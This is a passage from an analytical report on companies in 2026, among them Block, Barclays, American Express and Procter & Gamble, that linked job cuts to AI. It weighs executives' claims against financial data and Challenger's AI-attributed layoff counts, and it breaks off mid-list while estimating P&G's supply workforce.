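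### What Jack Dorsey said AI had changed

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that staff would fall from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to company filings cited by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate, so the plan meant losing at least 41% of them. Some affected employees were "entering into consultation", a step that many countries outside the US require before layoffs, so not all of the jobs were in the US.

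Dorsey's main claim was that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He wrote that a much smaller team could do more, and do it better, with the tools Block was building, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, told Fortune that the new tools had made leaders confident that smaller teams could handle "really meaningful bodies of work" (Estrada, 2026). One of those tools was goose, software that lets AI models carry out tasks across a company's systems.

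Dorsey's claim was about what smaller teams can do with AI. He did not say that software had already taken over the work of 4,000 people, and he did not break down the jobs by task. He also told shareholders that Block would focus on building four things. If the company dropped other projects, it would have needed fewer people even without AI.

### Healthy profits and earlier cuts

Block was profitable in 2025, with operating income of $1.71 billion. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services, rose 17% to $10.36 billion. Gross profit growth sped up from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the fourth.

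But Block had been shrinking for two years before Dorsey gave AI as the reason. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when he wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. By the end of 2025 the workforce was more than a fifth smaller. *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026), from The Block, a news site unrelated to the company, lists cuts of about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

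Another round of job cuts was already under way. On 7 February 2026, less than three weeks before the letter, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. Up to 10% of staff, or about 1,000 people, were at risk. If Block would have made all of those cuts anyway, they would account for up to a quarter of the total it announced on 26 February.

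Overhiring explains some of Block's decline from 13,000 employees, but it is less clear how much of the February cut it explains. Dorsey complained in 2023 that staff had grown faster than the business. That complaint would have been weaker by 2026, when the company had fewer staff and much higher gross profit.

Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the day after the company announced the cuts, Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that the stock had been lagging, which gave management a reason to want a dramatic plan. However, the letter announcing the cuts also reported strong results and raised the 2026 profit forecast, so the rise in the share price does not show how much investors valued the cuts alone, or whether they believed Block's explanation for them.

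### Output after the cuts

Block published its most detailed evidence in May, in the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Dorsey reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to the company's working code in mid-April as in January. Part of that increase comes from dividing the changes among fewer engineers, which raises the average. But Block would have had to lose 60% of its engineers for the total number of changes to stay level. If engineering shrank by the same 41% as the company, the total rose by almost half.

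A tool called Builderbot made 15% of the code changes, with people involved only in the final decision to release them. AI tools, including Builderbot, also reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April. These figures are good evidence that Block had automated some programming work. They don't show that the changes were as useful as before, since a company can make many small changes without improving its products much.

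Software quality seems to have held up. Block's rate of incidents after code changes was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. Block attributed this to its AI investments and a broader effort to improve reliability. Nearly two of the quarter's three months came before the layoffs, so the smaller team cannot account for most of the improvement, though Block said incident rates had continued to fall since the cuts.

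All of these measures concern software engineering. Block also employs people in customer service, risk control and sales, but the May letter has no comparable figures for them. Block expanded its field sales team in the US and abroad in the first quarter.

In August, Dorsey was still saying that AI helped Block ship products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy the strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

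Block's financial results are weaker evidence about AI. The company had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, but it had expected to record most of its $450 million to $500 million in restructuring charges that quarter, which would more than explain the loss. Gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter, slightly less than the 24% growth in the quarter before the cuts. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) attributes the third-quarter growth to Cash App and steady consumer spending.

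Block's adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and some other costs, rose 92% from a year earlier to $923 million in the third quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the strength almost entirely to Cash App's lending. That is hard to reconcile with Block's estimate that the February restructuring would save $800 million to $900 million a year. If Block was already saving at that rate, the cuts contributed $200 million to $225 million in the quarter, about half of the $443 million increase. A lower payroll raises profit whether AI does the work, the remaining staff work harder or the work goes undone.

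### More cuts in November

Dorsey had argued for a single large cut, saying repeated rounds were "destructive to morale" and to trust. But on 4 November, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their roles, Baller Alert reported, citing Business Insider. The company did not disclose how many. It had announced its third-quarter results the day before, and its shares rose 16% on the earnings and a higher forecast, according to *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026).

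The new cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. An internal notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. This wording is closer to a claim that software now does the work than anything in the February letter, but the cuts are less likely to raise Challenger's AI total. Challenger has little to record without a published number, and it might at most label wording this vague "possibly AI".

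Dorsey has also explained the 4,000 cuts in a way that relies less on AI. He blamed a chain of command that slowed the flow of information and favored a model with fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news report from December. The two explanations are compatible, since AI tools could pass on information that managers used to relay, and the February letter had also promised faster decisions. But companies were removing layers of management long before these tools existed, so the cuts are weaker evidence of what AI can do to the extent that Block made them to fix its hierarchy.

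### Block in the Challenger count

Block's cuts cannot explain the spring surge in AI-attributed cuts because the company announced them just before the surge. CFO Dive (2026) named Block and Amazon among the companies behind the technology industry's cuts in January and February. The firm evidently did not count Block under FinTech, which had only 672 cuts in the first quarter.

Blumenfeld reported that the firm attributed 4,680 cuts to AI in February. If it recorded 4,000 of Block's cuts under AI, which Dorsey's letter would justify, Block accounted for about 85% of the month's AI total. That share would be smaller if the firm left out Block's foreign jobs.

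### Who was behind the spring surge

From March through May, the firm attributed 75,410 job cuts to AI. It did not publish a list of the employers, but its tables by industry, state and reason help narrow down which companies they could be.

Technology companies announced 18,720 job cuts in March, primarily because of a workforce reduction that Dell disclosed in its annual filing, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026). If "primarily" means more than half, Dell accounted for at least 9,361 of them. Only two reasons had that many cuts in March: AI, with 15,341, and closings, with 13,931. A company-wide reduction doesn't fit well under closings, so Challenger probably recorded Dell's cuts under AI, unless it divided them among several reasons. If it recorded them all under AI, they made up at least 61% of March's AI total.

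The firm did not report what Dell had said about AI. Annual filings cover the previous year, so some of the jobs may have been cut well before March. If so, part of the jump in March is due to the timing of Dell's filing.

Texas had 19,712 job cuts in April, compared with 1,560 in January and February combined. The April figure is the state's total through May minus its first-quarter and May figures. Oracle, a software company based in Austin, had reportedly begun layoffs in late March without releasing a total. If Oracle accounted for most of the Texas cuts in April, it could have been the largest contributor to that month's 21,490 AI-attributed cuts. This is a guess, because several employers could have produced the Texas total and Oracle's cuts could have been recorded under several reasons.

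In May the largest share of job cuts shifted to California, which had 35,101, about four times as many as in April. Technology companies nationwide announced almost as many cuts that month, for all reasons, as employers in all industries attributed to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas called technology the main industry citing AI. The two totals are close partly by coincidence, since some technology companies gave other reasons for their cuts and some employers in other industries cited AI.

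The clearest cases outside technology were in finance. Employers attributed most of the 5,731 FinTech cuts in May to AI. Insurance cuts rose from 25 in April to 3,219 in May, when the insurance broker Acrisure announced about 2,250 cuts and cited AI. If the firm tracking job cuts counted Acrisure's under both insurance and AI, finance accounted for at least 5,100 (13%) of May's AI-attributed cuts, and technology for at most 87%.

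### What the companies said

*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a regularly updated tracker on the education site Programs.com, collects company statements about these layoffs. Its figures are worldwide, so they cannot simply be added to the Challenger count. The table below shows Block and three companies in the tracker that tied their 2026 cuts to AI.

| Company | Month | Announced cuts | What it said about AI | Closest claim |
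|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angi, a home-repair marketplace | January | 350 | It cited "AI-driven efficiency improvements" | Smaller teams can do the work with AI |
| Block | February | More than 4,000 (over 40%) | New tools let a much smaller team do more | Smaller teams can do the work with AI |
| Atlassian, a software company | March | 1,600 (10%) | It referred to the "AI era" and kept people with "transferable skills" | Unclear, perhaps a change in the skills it needs |
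| Acrisure | May | About 2,250 (11%) | It had to "push the pace" after investing in AI since 2020 | Unclear, perhaps the money is needed for AI |

None of the four companies clearly claimed that AI already did all the work of the people losing their jobs. Only Atlassian and Acrisure made their cuts during the surge. Even if all 3,850 of those cuts were in the US, they would equal about 5% of the AI-attributed total from March to May.

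Amazon's job cuts are less clearly tied to AI. When the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, senior vice president Beth Galetti cited advances in AI as one reason it could operate with fewer people. Amazon did not explicitly mention AI when it announced another round in January 2026. Duarte counts both rounds as AI-related, a looser standard than Challenger seems to use in its count.

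Meta's layoffs early in the year fit the claim that companies are cutting jobs because they need the money for AI. The cuts were in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked them to Meta's pivot to AI. That describes a change in priorities rather than AI taking over the employees' work. The description is the firm's and not a quotation from Meta.

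Andy Challenger said in the March report that technology companies were replacing some roles, because AI "can replace coding functions", and were also moving budgets toward AI "at the expense of jobs". In Blumenfeld's report on April's figures, Challenger said that technology companies were often citing AI spending and innovation as reasons for job cuts. Cuts made to pay for AI depend on how much a company wants to invest, so they could rise quickly even if the technology replaced few workers.

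### PayPal, Coinbase and the missing evidence

The payments company PayPal and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase probably also contributed to the FinTech total in May. PayPal planned to eliminate about 20% of its workforce and Coinbase cut 14%, according to *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story*, a TechRadar opinion article by the investor Murad Salikhov. The FinTech total does not show what either company said about its cuts or how many of them the firm attributed to AI.

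Salikhov doubted that AI explained the cuts in financial technology. He argued that if companies were replacing workers with AI, they should have figures to prove it, but they were not sharing any. Block is a partial exception, because it had published its engineering figures almost four months before his article appeared. It gave no similar figures for the rest of its staff, so his objection still applies to them.

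By early November PayPal had reduced its staff by more than 2,000 and its management positions by more than a quarter, according to 金融界's *“裁员”成财报季关键词!* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. Since 2,000 people is 20% of a 10,000-person workforce and PayPal's is much larger, it probably still had much of its planned 20% cut to make. The brief linked companies' improving profit margins to their use of AI for customer service and for flattening management. PayPal had also raised its forecast for annual earnings per share. As at Block, higher profits are equally consistent with automating work and with simply cutting payroll.

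## Barclays and other large banks

On 22 October 2026, Barclays said it would eliminate about 5,000 jobs worldwide by the end of the year, and its executives named AI as one of several reasons. Barclays is a British bank, so at most its American cuts belong in the Challenger count. In the Newsweek article *AI is coming for bankers*, Cameron (2026) nevertheless cited the Challenger figures as a sign that AI threatens the whole economy and presented Barclays as further proof, although the bank's executives had given AI a smaller role.

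### What Barclays announced

Barclays disclosed the cuts with its third-quarter results. The 5,000 jobs include 1,000 that it had already cut in the first half of the year, according to *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026), which quotes from the results speech. The other 4,000 were due to go in the third and fourth quarters, according to *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026). The third quarter had ended three weeks before the announcement, so some of those jobs had probably gone too.

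The bank had about 93,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to 杨 (2026), in *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*, a Chinese news brief on the results. The cuts are therefore 5.4% of staff, which Barclays rounded to 5%. Reports differ on what the 5,000 figure refers to. Mawson describes jobs eliminated, which would leave Barclays free to hire for other work. Ingham (2026), in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*, wrote that the bank was reducing its headcount by about 5%. If Ingham is right, Barclays should have about 88,000 employees at the end of 2026.

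Cameron reported that executives expected the changes to affect the bank's UK arm most. Barclays gave no regional breakdown, according to DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026), so staff at the bank's large Glasgow campus could not tell how many of them would be affected.

When Barclays announced the cuts, its pre-tax profit had risen 12% from a year earlier to £2.3 billion, slightly below the £2.4 billion analysts expected, and it also announced another £500 million of share buybacks. The stated aim of the cuts was to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment", according to The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). The bank had been looking for savings long before October, as it was nearing the end of a three-year program to lower costs and invest in technology.

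### Which work had changed

Anna Cross, the finance director, said about 60% of the restructuring related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Cameron's article replaces "including" with "meaning", which makes it sound as if all the support cuts fell on developers. A bank's support functions also include departments such as finance, legal and personnel.

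If Cross's 60% applies to jobs, about 3,000 of the 5,000 are in support functions. Developers are some of those 3,000, but she did not say how many. She therefore linked AI to fewer than 3,000 of the cuts, possibly far fewer.

If AI tools help a team finish its work in four days instead of five, the bank can ask for more software or employ fewer developers. Banks usually have long lists of software they want to build, so Barclays could have kept the same number of developers and worked through its list faster. It decided to use at least part of the gain to cut costs.

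Barclays gave other explanations for the changes in its call centers and branches.

| Work | What Barclays reported | What it credited |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | Fewer developers | AI |
| Customers' calls | 10% fewer over the past year | Better technology for customers |
| Answering those calls | More productive staff | Better technology in call centers |
| Branches | About 10% fewer employees per branch | Changes to branch staffing |

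Some of the technology in the middle two rows may include AI. But a banking app can reduce calls without AI by letting customers replace a lost card or dispute a payment, and banks were moving customers to apps well before today's AI models existed. The change in branches could come from shorter opening hours or from giving each employee a wider range of tasks.

Barclays chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan said that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had saved more than a million hours, according to eFinancialCareers, a finance job site. A million hours is roughly a year's work for 590 full-time employees, at about 1,700 hours each. Spread across 93,000 people, it is about 11 hours per person.

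Savings of a day and a half per person are hard to turn into job cuts because they don't eliminate any one person's work. Even if Barclays had made all the savings in a single year and turned every hour saved into job cuts, Copilot would account for only about 12% of the 5,000. That figure excludes the bank's more than 250 other AI tools, and tools for developers could save much more time per person.

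Barclays was still testing some of its AI in October. Ingham noted that the bank was one of eight firms in a program run by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, which supervises firms as they test AI applications. Testing began in April and was due to finish by the end of the year. The applications Barclays was testing there are unlikely to explain the 1,000 jobs it had eliminated by the end of June.

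### Older systems and the £1.1 billion

Venkatakrishnan described a broader overhaul of the bank's technology that included standardizing data, modernizing infrastructure and simplifying processes. He said the cuts mainly affected "operational and functional roles" and resulted from "investments which we've made in technology over a number of years", Norman reported. Cameron quoted him describing "modernizing" and "harmonizing our systems" as groundwork for using AI more fully.

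Merging systems can eliminate jobs without any AI. Suppose a bank keeps its mortgage customers in one system and its credit card customers in another. It needs developers to maintain both, and when a customer with both products moves house, someone has to enter the new address twice. Other employees find and correct mismatched records. Moving all customers to a single system would eliminate much of this work and the cost of running the second system.

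The merger also makes AI more useful. Software that answers customers' questions or checks their applications needs one reliable record for each customer, and it will make mistakes if two systems have conflicting records. A bank that merges its systems and then adds AI may cut jobs that neither step would have eliminated alone, so it may be impossible to attribute every cut to one step or the other.

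Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion in gross efficiency savings in 2027. Dividing that by 5,000 jobs gives £220,000 per job, more than most support staff are likely to cost even with pensions and payroll taxes. If the average cost were £100,000, the job cuts would save £500 million, less than half of the total. The rest would have to come from sources such as retired systems, cheaper suppliers, smaller offices or job cuts in other years. The £1.1 billion is therefore a poor measure of what Barclays saves by replacing people with AI.

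"Gross" means the bank has not subtracted the cost of achieving the savings, such as severance pay and new software. It also plans to invest some of the savings, so its total costs may fall by much less than £1.1 billion.

Still, the savings are large enough to matter to investors. Barclays' costs equaled 62% of its income in the third quarter, down from 63% a year earlier. If income stayed at the third quarter's £7.4 billion a quarter, saving the full £1.1 billion a year would lower that ratio by nearly four percentage points. The bank aims to save more than £2 billion across 2026 to 2028. A bank under pressure to meet such a target has reason to cut jobs whether or not AI can do the work.

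### The dispute over cause

Venkatakrishnan said Barclays would use AI "at scale" but called it "the icing on the cake, not the cake". He was describing the bank's technology program, which adds AI on top of better data and infrastructure. Critics of the cuts have treated the remark as an admission about the 5,000 jobs. It suggests that the bank's savings depend more on the overhaul than on AI, but it doesn't show how many jobs each accounts for.

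Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, accused Barclays of "using AI as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". The bank's long-running cost program gives this charge of AI washing some support. But Barclays gave AI a smaller role in the cuts than the headlines suggested. Cross explicitly linked AI to developers, and the chief executive played down its role the same day. A bank looking for an excuse would probably have blamed AI more.

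Graham also said that employers should improve workers' skills so that they stay employed as technology changes their workplaces. This assumes that technology is changing the work, which seems to conflict with her calling AI an excuse. The two complaints are consistent if she means that Barclays could have retrained people for new work but instead used AI to justify dismissing them.

In its reply to Newsweek, Barclays pointed to its investments in staff, including £150 million for "our colleagues’ future skills by 2030". That is about £1,600 per employee over the whole period, and about a seventh of the gross savings the bank expects in 2027 alone. The reply addresses Graham's complaint about training, but does not say whether the people losing their jobs will benefit or how many of the cuts are due to AI.

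Barclays had sounded more reassuring in April, when Vim Maru, who runs Barclays UK, compared AI with the arrival of cash machines. He said banks had then moved staff to other work instead of making them redundant. Ingham reported that Maru was cautious about what AI would mean for the workforce. By the end of June, Barclays had cut 1,000 jobs across the group.

Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also reducing costs and modernizing its technology. But he considered the announcement a sign that investment in AI was "beginning to influence employment decisions in banking". His view fits the executives' statements best. He did not estimate how many of the jobs would have survived without AI. Barclays has not published the figures needed for such an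 estimate, such as how many developers it is cutting and how much more work the remaining ones complete.

### Standard Chartered and HSBC

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, plans to cut more than 7,000 jobs in its corporate functions by 2030 as it uses more AI and automation. Cameron, writing on 23 October, placed the announcement a month earlier, but Mawson dated it to May. May is almost certainly right, because PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026), published on 7 June, already linked to a story about the cuts. The link text put the number at 8,000.

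Standard Chartered plans more job cuts than Barclays but will make them much more slowly. If spread evenly over four years, its 7,000 cuts would average 1,750 a year, about a third of the number Barclays planned for 2026 alone. The slower pace lets Standard Chartered rely more on resignations and retirements. The plan also depends more on what AI will be able to do in 2029, which the bank could only guess at in May 2026.

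The HSBC cuts are less certain because Bloomberg's report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans. According to Cameron, Bloomberg reported in early October that HSBC would eliminate roughly half of the management and specialist positions in its UK wealth division and reduce its financial advisers by 70%. Bloomberg described the cuts as part of an effort to use AI to serve affluent clients more efficiently. These percentages could still mean a small number of people, since they apply to one division in one country.

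If the report is accurate, HSBC is going further than Barclays by cutting financial advisers, who deal directly with clients and bring in revenue. Barclays is mostly cutting back-office jobs. Clients who dislike getting advice from software can move their money to another bank, so HSBC would risk losing business while saving on salaries. It could also be deciding that personal advice costs too much to provide to some clients, and that AI is a cheaper substitute even though it does only part of an adviser's job.

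Maple and David Parsons, an employment lawyer at Mishcon de Reya, see a change in who is at risk. Maple said that earlier discussion had focused on routine and entry-level work, but that AI was increasingly automating specialist work such as software development and analysis. Parsons told Bloomberg that "middle office is vulnerable", PYMNTS reported. The middle office includes staff who check risks and compliance for client-facing bankers. He also warned that banks could face discrimination claims if their cuts fell mainly on junior workers or on administrative staff who are mostly women.

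Late in 2025, Morgan Stanley warned that more than 200,000 banking jobs in Europe could be at risk over the next five years. Such expectations have often been premature. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents across many industries expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year, Mawson reported. A year later, only 14% said it had, but the share expecting reductions over the following year had risen to 39%.

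### Headcount at the largest US banks

Headcount at the largest US banks fell by more than 10,000, according to reports in July 2026. Headcount is a better record of what employers do than an announcement, because it counts the people still on the payroll. However, it reflects hiring, layoffs, resignations and the sale of whole businesses, so a fall does not show how people left or whether AI played a part.

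A drop of 10,000 is also small, at about 1% of the roughly one million people the six largest banks employ. If even 5% of those employees resigned or retired in a year, 50,000 jobs would become vacant, and the banks could shrink by 10,000 without layoffs by leaving one vacancy in five unfilled. Such a reduction probably wouldn't appear in either the Challenger count or the official estimate of layoffs and discharges.

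Goldman Sachs was an early example of this quieter approach. In October 2025 it told staff to expect a limited reduction in roles and slower hiring as part of its AI program, but gave no number. Slower hiring gives a bank time to see whether AI can do the work. If it can't, the bank can start recruiting again, whereas a bank that has dismissed experienced people may struggle to replace them.

This approach hurts people who have not yet been hired. Bloomberg reported in June that students who had counted on banking for its stability and high salaries were finding it harder to get their first jobs. AI may be one reason, but banks also hire fewer graduates when they expect weaker business or want to cut costs.

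## American Express and other card and payment companies

On 23 October 2026, the day after Barclays announced its cuts, American Express said it would eliminate about 5% of its positions worldwide. American Express, or Amex, issues credit cards and runs the network that handles payments on them. Its finance chief said the cuts would prepare the company for AI, and several headlines repeated his claim. Yet Challenger attributed only 1,265 job cuts to AI in all of October, probably mainly because most of the jobs in the month's best-known announcements were outside the US.

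### What American Express announced

Chief executive Stephen Squeri announced the cuts on the third-quarter earnings call but did not say how many jobs would go. Amex had about 76,800 employees at the end of 2025, so 5% would be 3,840. A spokesperson later estimated 3,500 cuts in a workforce of roughly 78,000, or about 4.5%, according to EconoTimes' *American Express Spokesperson Estimates About 3,500 Job Cuts* (2026). Squeri may have rounded up to 5%. Amex did not identify the teams or locations affected, or give a timetable.

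The company recorded a pre-tax restructuring charge of $336 million. If all of it went to 3,500 departing employees, they would get an average of $96,000 each. That would be generous for junior staff and fits a plan to remove managers, but the charge may also cover other costs.

Amex's quarterly revenue rose 9% to a record $20.1 billion, and its net income rose 28% to $3.7 billion. Some of that income came from the sale of Amex's stake in Global Business Travel Group, which brought a gain of $982 million before tax. Adjusted earnings per share, which exclude the gain, rose 13%. Sellers (2026) reported in *Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers* that part of the gain is paying for the restructuring. The sale may help explain the timing of the restructuring, since a large one-time charge is easier to absorb in a quarter with a larger one-time gain.

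Investors had rewarded Block, but Amex's shares fell that morning. The drop was roughly 3%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Amex to cut 5 per cent of workforce 'to prepare for AI'* (2026). It is poor evidence of what investors thought of the cuts, because the stock often falls after good results. Before the market opened, Truist analyst Brian Foran noted that a decline that day would be the ninth in 11 quarters in which Amex had beaten expectations, according to KSL's *AmEx lifts 2026 profit forecast, plans to cut 5% of workforce* (2026).

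The 2026 job cuts were American Express's first major ones in roughly a decade, according to The New Indian Express' *American Express profits rise; company plans to cut workforce by 5%* (2026). In 2013 Amex announced 5,400 cuts, mostly in its travel business, as customers moved their bookings online. It was clear how technology reduced that work, because a customer who books a flight on a website doesn't need an agent. Amex has not described any comparable change behind the 2026 cuts.

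Announced job cuts can be larger than the net reduction in a company's workforce. In the earlier round, Amex's 5,400 cuts equaled about 8.5% of staff, but Newsday reported that the company expected its workforce to shrink by only 4% to 6% that year because new hiring would offset some of the cuts.

### Removing managers before automating their work

Christophe Le Caillec, Amex's chief financial officer, described AI's role in an interview with CNBC. "You don't want to automate processes that are not optimally structured," he said. He said Amex would first remove layers of management and have more people report to each manager, then automate more work over "the coming quarters and the coming years".

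Suppose 64 people at a card company handle disputed charges. If each manager supervises four people, the department needs 16 team leaders, four managers above them and one head, or 21 managers in three layers. If each manager supervises eight, it needs eight team leaders and one head. That removes 12 management jobs without changing the number of people who handle disputes.

Le Caillec's order makes sense if the old structure creates unnecessary work. Suppose a large refund in that department needs approval from a team leader, a manager and the head. If the company automated this process, it would pay for software that sent each request through all three. If it first decided that one approval was enough, it would have less to automate and customers would get their money sooner.

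Amex is cutting jobs before most of the automation is in place, which is different from AI having replaced the workers. The company would save on salaries even if the automation failed, as long as the remaining managers could handle larger teams.

Squeri's account gives little support to the possibility that a plan to automate with AI led Amex to cut management layers it would otherwise have kept. He said he had asked senior leaders earlier in the year to streamline their organizations, focus on the most critical work and remove layers that slowed decisions. A company could do all of this without AI, and many have. Sellers reported that in a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their organization had cut management layers.

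Squeri discussed AI for about 10 minutes on the call, mostly as a way to tailor offers and services to cardholders. On productivity and automation, he said only that Amex was using AI "to do all of those things too", according to Rogers (2026) in *American Express to make job cuts as AI revolution ramps up*.

AI seems to have a more direct effect on customer service at Amex. The company has launched its first AI voice agents and given staff AI tools for resolving complaints and disputes. In July, Squeri said Amex was adding fewer customer service representatives (Adams, 2026, *How AI is changing work at Amex*). If AI was the reason, it was already reducing employment there through slower hiring rather than job cuts.

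Squeri also said in July that Amex was reducing its backlog of technology projects. Barclays, by contrast, used at least part of its developers' higher productivity to cut jobs.

### Visa and Chime in July

Two other payment companies had cited AI when they announced cuts in the last week of July. Visa cut 2,600 jobs, or 7% of its staff. Chime, a much smaller company that offers bank accounts and loans through an app, laid off 10% of its staff, which was probably far fewer people.

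| Company | Month | Announced cuts | Role it gave AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | July | 2,600 (7%) | AI was helping to speed up a change in how the company worked |
| Chime | July | 10% of staff | AI was part of the explanation for the downsizing |
| American Express | October | About 3,500 (about 5%) | The cuts would prepare the company to automate later |

Visa presented its cuts as a way to free money for growth. Chief executive Ryan McInerney wrote that "AI is also helping to accelerate this evolution", and the word "also" suggests that other changes were already under way. Still, McInerney came closer than Le Caillec to saying what AI was doing at the time.

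Adams (2026) wrote in *The lessons Chime and Visa's layoffs have for banks* that machine learning was changing how customers got access to financial products and making some work less necessary, though bots usually weren't replacing workers directly. For example, a customer who gets a loan decision in an app may never call the lender, so the lender needs fewer people to answer the phone even if no bot answers calls in their place.

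Challenger listed AI as the reason for Visa's cuts. If all 2,600 jobs had been in the US, Visa would have accounted for 24% of July's 10,970 AI-attributed cuts. The actual share was probably smaller, because Visa has staff in many countries.

### Why October's AI count stayed so low

Amex and Barclays, which also issues credit cards in the US, together announced about 8,500 job cuts on consecutive days. That is nearly seven times the number Challenger attributed to AI in the whole month. News coverage made the companies' figures and Challenger's look closely connected. For example, Sellers cited the Challenger total through September in his article on Amex, although Challenger may never have counted most of the Amex jobs.

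At the end of 2025, Amex had 25,900 employees in the US, about a third of its workforce, and 50,900 elsewhere, according to Rogers. If Amex cut 5% of its staff in every country, it would eliminate about 1,300 US jobs, slightly more than the total attributed to AI in October. Amex has not said where the cuts will fall, so the US share may be quite different.

| US share of Amex's cuts | US jobs, if it cuts 3,500 worldwide | US jobs, if it cuts 3,840 worldwide |
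|---|---|---|
| 20% | 700 | 768 |
| 33.7%, the same as its share of staff | 1,180 | 1,295 |
| 50% | 1,750 | 1,920 |

In 2013 Amex said it would spread its cuts proportionately between the US and other markets. The 2026 plan could fall more heavily on the US, since it targets management and the company's head office is in New York, or on other countries if Amex has more layers of supervisors in its service centers there.

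Even so, the calculation shows that a large global announcement can add relatively few job cuts to the US count. With a proportional split, around 2,300 of the 3,500 Amex cuts would be outside the US. Most of the cuts at Barclays, a British bank, are probably outside the US too. Location could therefore explain most of the gap between the cuts reported in headlines and the US total attributed to AI.

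However, it cannot account for all of it. If Challenger had counted a proportional share of the 3,500 cuts under AI, Amex would have made up 1,180 of October's 1,265 AI-attributed cuts, leaving 85 for all other US employers in a year when no other month's AI total was below 3,400. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Challenger recorded at least some of Amex's US cuts under another reason.

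Restructuring is the obvious alternative to AI as the recorded reason for the Amex cuts. Amex called its charge a restructuring charge, and Squeri explained the cuts as a way to improve efficiency and make decisions faster. The Reuters report that KSL carried describes them as "part of a restructuring" and doesn't mention AI, but Daily Voice's *American Express To Slash 3,500 Jobs In Sweeping Restructuring* (2026) lists lower costs, greater efficiency and preparation for AI as the company's aims. A researcher who had to choose one reason could defend restructuring, cost-cutting or AI, depending partly on which article they read.

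The best argument for attributing the American Express cuts to AI is Challenger's treatment of Visa. Like Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, Amex's finance chief, Christophe Le Caillec, linked AI to particular cuts and not just to the company's general plans. But Le Caillec did so in a television interview, and he is not the company's chief executive.

If the firm did not exclude foreign jobs from its count, it must have listed at least 2,235 of the 3,500 cuts under reasons other than AI, because the AI total for the entire country was only 1,265.

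It is less likely that Challenger counted the Amex cuts in a later month because of a simple delay. Visa announced its cuts in the last week of July, and Challenger still included them in its July report. Amex announced its cuts on 23 October, more than a week before the month ended. October's AI total was still 1,265 when *Human Resources Director* reported November's figures, so there is no sign that Challenger had since added the Amex cuts to it.

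The firm may have had a reason to wait, though. Without a US number from Amex, its researchers could either estimate one or wait until layoff notices showed how many American jobs were involved. If they entered about 1,200 jobs under AI in November, those would have been only about 6% of that month's total of 20,992, too few to stand out.

Chime's cuts are just as hard to find in Challenger's figures. Challenger recorded no FinTech cuts in July, although Chime, a financial technology company, announced its layoffs before the month ended. Challenger may have classed Chime as a financial company, counted its cuts in August or missed them.

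## Procter & Gamble and Allstate

Job cuts attributed to AI jumped from 1,265 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger named two employers outside technology, Procter & Gamble (P&G) and Allstate, as examples of the change, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). P&G makes household goods such as Tide detergent, and Allstate sells car and home insurance. P&G's job-cut plan alone probably accounted for more than half of November's AI total, although the plan is worldwide, runs until 2030 and relies heavily on robots and older automation.

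### What Procter & Gamble announced

On 19 November, Luc Reynaert, P&G's chief product supply officer, told investors that the company would cut 20% to 30% of its jobs in product supply (manufacturing and logistics) by 2030, including contractors. The cuts are part of a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report from the investor day.

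P&G gave only percentages, so the number of people depends on the size of the workforce they apply to. Three estimates are in circulation:

- 65,000 product-supply workers worldwide, a figure P&G had published earlier, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Procter & Gamble to cut 20 to 30 percent of product supply* (2026), an article from a socialist outlet that opposes the cuts
- 52,000 employees in 35 countries, from an earlier P&G filing cited in trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), an Austrian news report
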